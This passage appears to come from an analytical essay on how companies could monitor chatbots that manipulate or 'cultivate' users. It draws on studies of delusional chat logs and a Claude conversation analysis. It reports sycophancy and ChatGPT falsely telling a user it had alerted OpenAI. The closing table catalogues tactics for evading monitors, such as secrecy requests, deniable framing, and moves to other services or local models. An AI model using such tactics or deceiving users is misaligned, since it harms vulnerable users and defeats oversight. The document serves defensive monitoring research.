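| --- | --- | --- |
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 0.50 |
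| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 0.24 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 0.89 |
| Refers to a non-romantic bond with the user | 10.8% | 0.03 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 0.90 |
| Claims a connection that others don't have with the user | 7.7% | 0.61 |

Each kappa is based on only 20 messages, so the values are rough. Over all 560 test messages, the software's kappa with the human majority was 0.566, and agreement among the humans was 0.613 on a similar measure. So part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as, for example, grand significance. In a few cases where the software and the human raters disagreed, the researchers thought on reflection that the software was right.

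The software rarely missed a code that the humans saw, but it marked many that they didn't. Among the randomly chosen messages, which made up half of the test, it marked 49 as matching a code, and a majority of the humans agreed on only 19. That is a false-positive rate of about 12%. A detector with that rate would raise more than 100 false alarms for every real instance of something that occurs in 0.1% of messages. A detector designed for one sign would probably do better, since the software was already quite accurate at recognising romantic interest and claims of sentience. But even with a stricter threshold for users' violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 matches when they checked them by hand.

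A bigger limitation is that the study can't be used to calculate likelihood ratios, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and so had no comparison group. The chatbots in these logs claim a special connection in 7.7% of their messages. The likelihood ratio would be 1.1 if ordinary chatbots do so in 7% of their messages, and 77 if they do so in 0.1%. Moore and colleagues say that their codes are not meant for telling delusional conversations from others.

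The available rates concern delusion rather than cultivation, and none of the codes used to label the logs covers requests for secrecy or suggestions to move the conversation elsewhere. The closest code is for claims of a special connection, which appeared at least five times in the logs of 17 of the 19 users. Telling a user that "no one else" understands him may discourage him from confiding in others, but it isn't a request for secrecy.

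Some of these signs also accompany heavy use. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either side as after other messages at the same point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic. In either case, a monitor that looked for romance would mostly flag heavy users, whether or not anyone was cultivating them.

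### Allan Brooks's chats

Allan Brooks, who had mistakenly believed that he had discovered new mathematics, gave his full ChatGPT transcript to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Futurism reports that Adler ran classifiers on it that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* gives the sample as 200 messages. According to Futurism, OpenAI has not said whether it uses these classifiers on real conversations, and Adler thinks it should be doing far more.

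How easily a monitor could detect rates that high again depends on how often ordinary chatbots do the same thing. If ordinary chatbots show unwavering agreement in 60% of their messages, a monitor that adds up likelihood ratios would need only about 77 messages at Brooks's rate to overcome a base rate of 1 in 100,000. If the ordinary figure is 80%, it would need about 1,400. Both counts are probably too low, because they assume independent messages and this conversation returned to the same discovery for three weeks.

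The classifiers measure sycophancy, so a high score wouldn't show that ChatGPT was cultivating Brooks. It would still have been a good reason to intervene, because a company doesn't need to know why its model keeps telling a man he has transformed mathematics before stopping it. Sycophancy is also probably far more common than cultivation, so an alarm for sycophancy would be right much more often than one for cultivation.

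Fortune (2025) reports that Adler's analysis also found that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had alerted OpenAI to their conversation. This matters for detection because users can report a chatbot themselves, and a user who believes the company already knows has less reason to do so.

ChatGPT may have made this claim without trying to keep Brooks from complaining. Chatbots often claim abilities they lack. Moore and colleagues' software found such claims in 36.7% of the chatbots' messages, though it agreed poorly with human raters about which messages contained them. A model that has learned to be reassuring could easily invent a report. Still, the claim would be a much better target for a monitor than flattery, because the company can check it against its own records. If no report exists, the claim is false whatever its cause, and the company can correct it without deciding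 whether the model is cultivating the user.

Adler's reaction is a warning about relying on human reviewers. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User Into Severe Mental Breakdown* that Adler, who had spent nearly four years at OpenAI working to make its models less harmful, began to doubt his own expertise after reading the conversation. A reviewer who has only ten minutes and knows less about the system might be easier to convince.

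### 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing ordinary use. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using Anthropic's tool Clio so that the researchers didn't have to read the chats. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really his own, or act in ways that don't fit his values.

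Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk and on conditions that might worsen it, including attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Opus also summarised the relevant behaviour, and software grouped the summaries.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe risks for moral judgments and actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

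These figures help show how often innocent conversations contain things that a monitor for cultivation might look for. They don't measure how often cultivation happens, because in the summaries users mostly sought the agreement or instructions they got, and Claude went along with them.

Some tactics leave detectable traces. In one group of summaries, Claude judged users' partners to be "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave or block them. This group belongs to a set of 7,883 conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorted moral judgments, about 1 in 190 of the total. The users had asked for a verdict on their relationships, and some of the partners may have been abusive, but a detector that treated such advice as a sign of isolation would flag many of these conversations. In another group, users who were attached to a chatbot kept "memory files" to preserve its identity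 between sessions. These resemble the persona files that users carry to other models, although the users in this group were still talking to Claude.

The premise that ordinary chatbots rarely make suspicious requests is therefore doubtful if any advice to avoid someone, or any attempt to preserve a character, counts as suspicious. It is still plausible that they rarely ask a user, unprompted, to hide what they have asked him to do. Sharma and colleagues did not count such requests, so the rate could be well below or well above the 0.1% in the illustration.

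Measuring rare labels also requires a very accurate classifier. Opus came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, which is good enough to describe broad patterns. But the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that humans rated "moderate" could be rated "severe" and still count as a match. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% that received that rating. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

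Users' ratings would probably not expose cultivation either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted against their values, often with regret. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, but the pattern is consistent with people disliking bad advice only once they recognise it.

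Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations. If Martin started a new chat each evening, his six weeks would look like 42 unrelated conversations, and nothing would link a request for secrecy in one to a favour in another. Moore and colleagues had long histories, including 121,415 messages from one person over 583 days, but only from 19 people who had already come to harm. To estimate how much a secrecy request reveals, researchers would also need long histories from ordinary users, which are among the most intimate data a chatbot company holds.

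### What closer monitoring would cost users

One argument for closer monitoring is that users can't easily protect themselves from cultivation, because it works only while they don't recognise it. Closer monitoring could also help with dangers that are known to exist. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which researchers hope to find markers in chat logs that predict an acute mental health crisis. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, suggests that companies could then restrict access to the chatbot or, for children, alert parents. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. The base rate for a detector of people in crisis would therefore be far higher than for a detector of cultivation, so a much larger share of its flags would be correct.

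But reviewers would be reading conversations like those of the vulnerable users in that study, who wrote about abuse, suicidal thoughts and financial collapse. Most had some other support, though with gaps, and some might not have written to the chatbot at all if they had expected a stranger to read it. False alarms would mostly affect people like them, because most of the relevant signs appear in personal conversations and few in programmers' conversations. If each of the 120,000 weekly false alarms involved a different person, they would affect more than 6 million users a year.

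Some responses to an alarm could do more harm than the monitoring itself. If a chatbot advised a woman to hide her plans from a violent partner, the conversation would fully match the basic secrecy sign. If the company then notified her emergency contact, and that contact was her partner, the notification could put her life at risk.

Closer monitoring could also make a user's switch to a local model, or to a service that keeps no chats, weaker evidence of cultivation. Ordinary users who object to monitoring can switch too, and a helpful chatbot would tell them how. No company could then help them if something went wrong.

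These objections apply less to checks of the model's conduct than to checks of users. In a case of cultivation the company is investigating the model, so it can often act without learning who the user is. Software could scan the chatbot's messages for requests that the user hide something, and a different model could then take over the reply, with no employee reading anything. Users would still lose some privacy, because a chatbot's messages repeat much of what the user has told it, and someone would eventually have to read some of them to check that the software worked.

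The company could also check for a problem with the model before looking for individual victims. In the illustration, about 1,200 ordinary accounts showed both signs, and cultivation added 480. Chance would make the ordinary count vary by only about 35, so a company that knew the expected count would notice the excess, even though it couldn't tell which accounts made it up. It could then test the model on invented conversations, without involving any users.

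A rise in secrecy requests would be hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues looked at a year of rated conversations and found that the share with moderate or severe risk had risen, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models at about that time, but users might also have become more open about their problems, or different people might have started giving ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these causes. To do so for secrecy requests, the company would have to give different models to randomly chosen groups of users at the same time and compare them, which would come too late for the first people affected.

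On balance, the case for automatically checking what models write is much stronger than the case for having people read more users' chats. Automatic checks examine the model, which is the party under suspicion, and they can trigger a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. If employees read every flagged account, they would see the chats of about a thousand innocent people for each real case. That estimate assumes a base rate that is a guess and may be too high.

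### The tactics compared

The last column rates the evidence that chatbots write such messages at all. None of that evidence establishes that a chatbot wrote one to avoid its monitors.

| Tactic | Whom it hides from | What exposes it | Main innocent look-alike | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless-looking messages | Detectors that read one message at a time | Weak signs added up over weeks, and the eventual request for a favour | Companionship and ordinary sycophancy | Good that chatbots write them and that message filters miss friendly manipulation |
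| Deniable framing | Reviewers, and sometimes the user | Real places, times and actions, or several hints with the same purpose | Role-play and games | Moderate for fiction that leads to real actions, but mostly from one side of a lawsuit |
| Request for secrecy | Family and friends, but not the company | The request itself, which stays in the log | Advice to victims of abuse, surprise parties, role-play | Moderate that companion characters make such requests, but nobody knows how often |
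| Move to another company's service | The original provider | An unprompted suggestion to leave, if a monitor reads it in time | A cheaper or more private service, or the loss of a favourite model | Moderate that chatbots sometimes suggest it, weak on how often or why |
| Move to a local model | Every provider | The suggestion, the setup instructions, and a purchase that the family may notice | Privacy, saving money, or a technical hobby | Weak, because in the closest known case the user had the idea |
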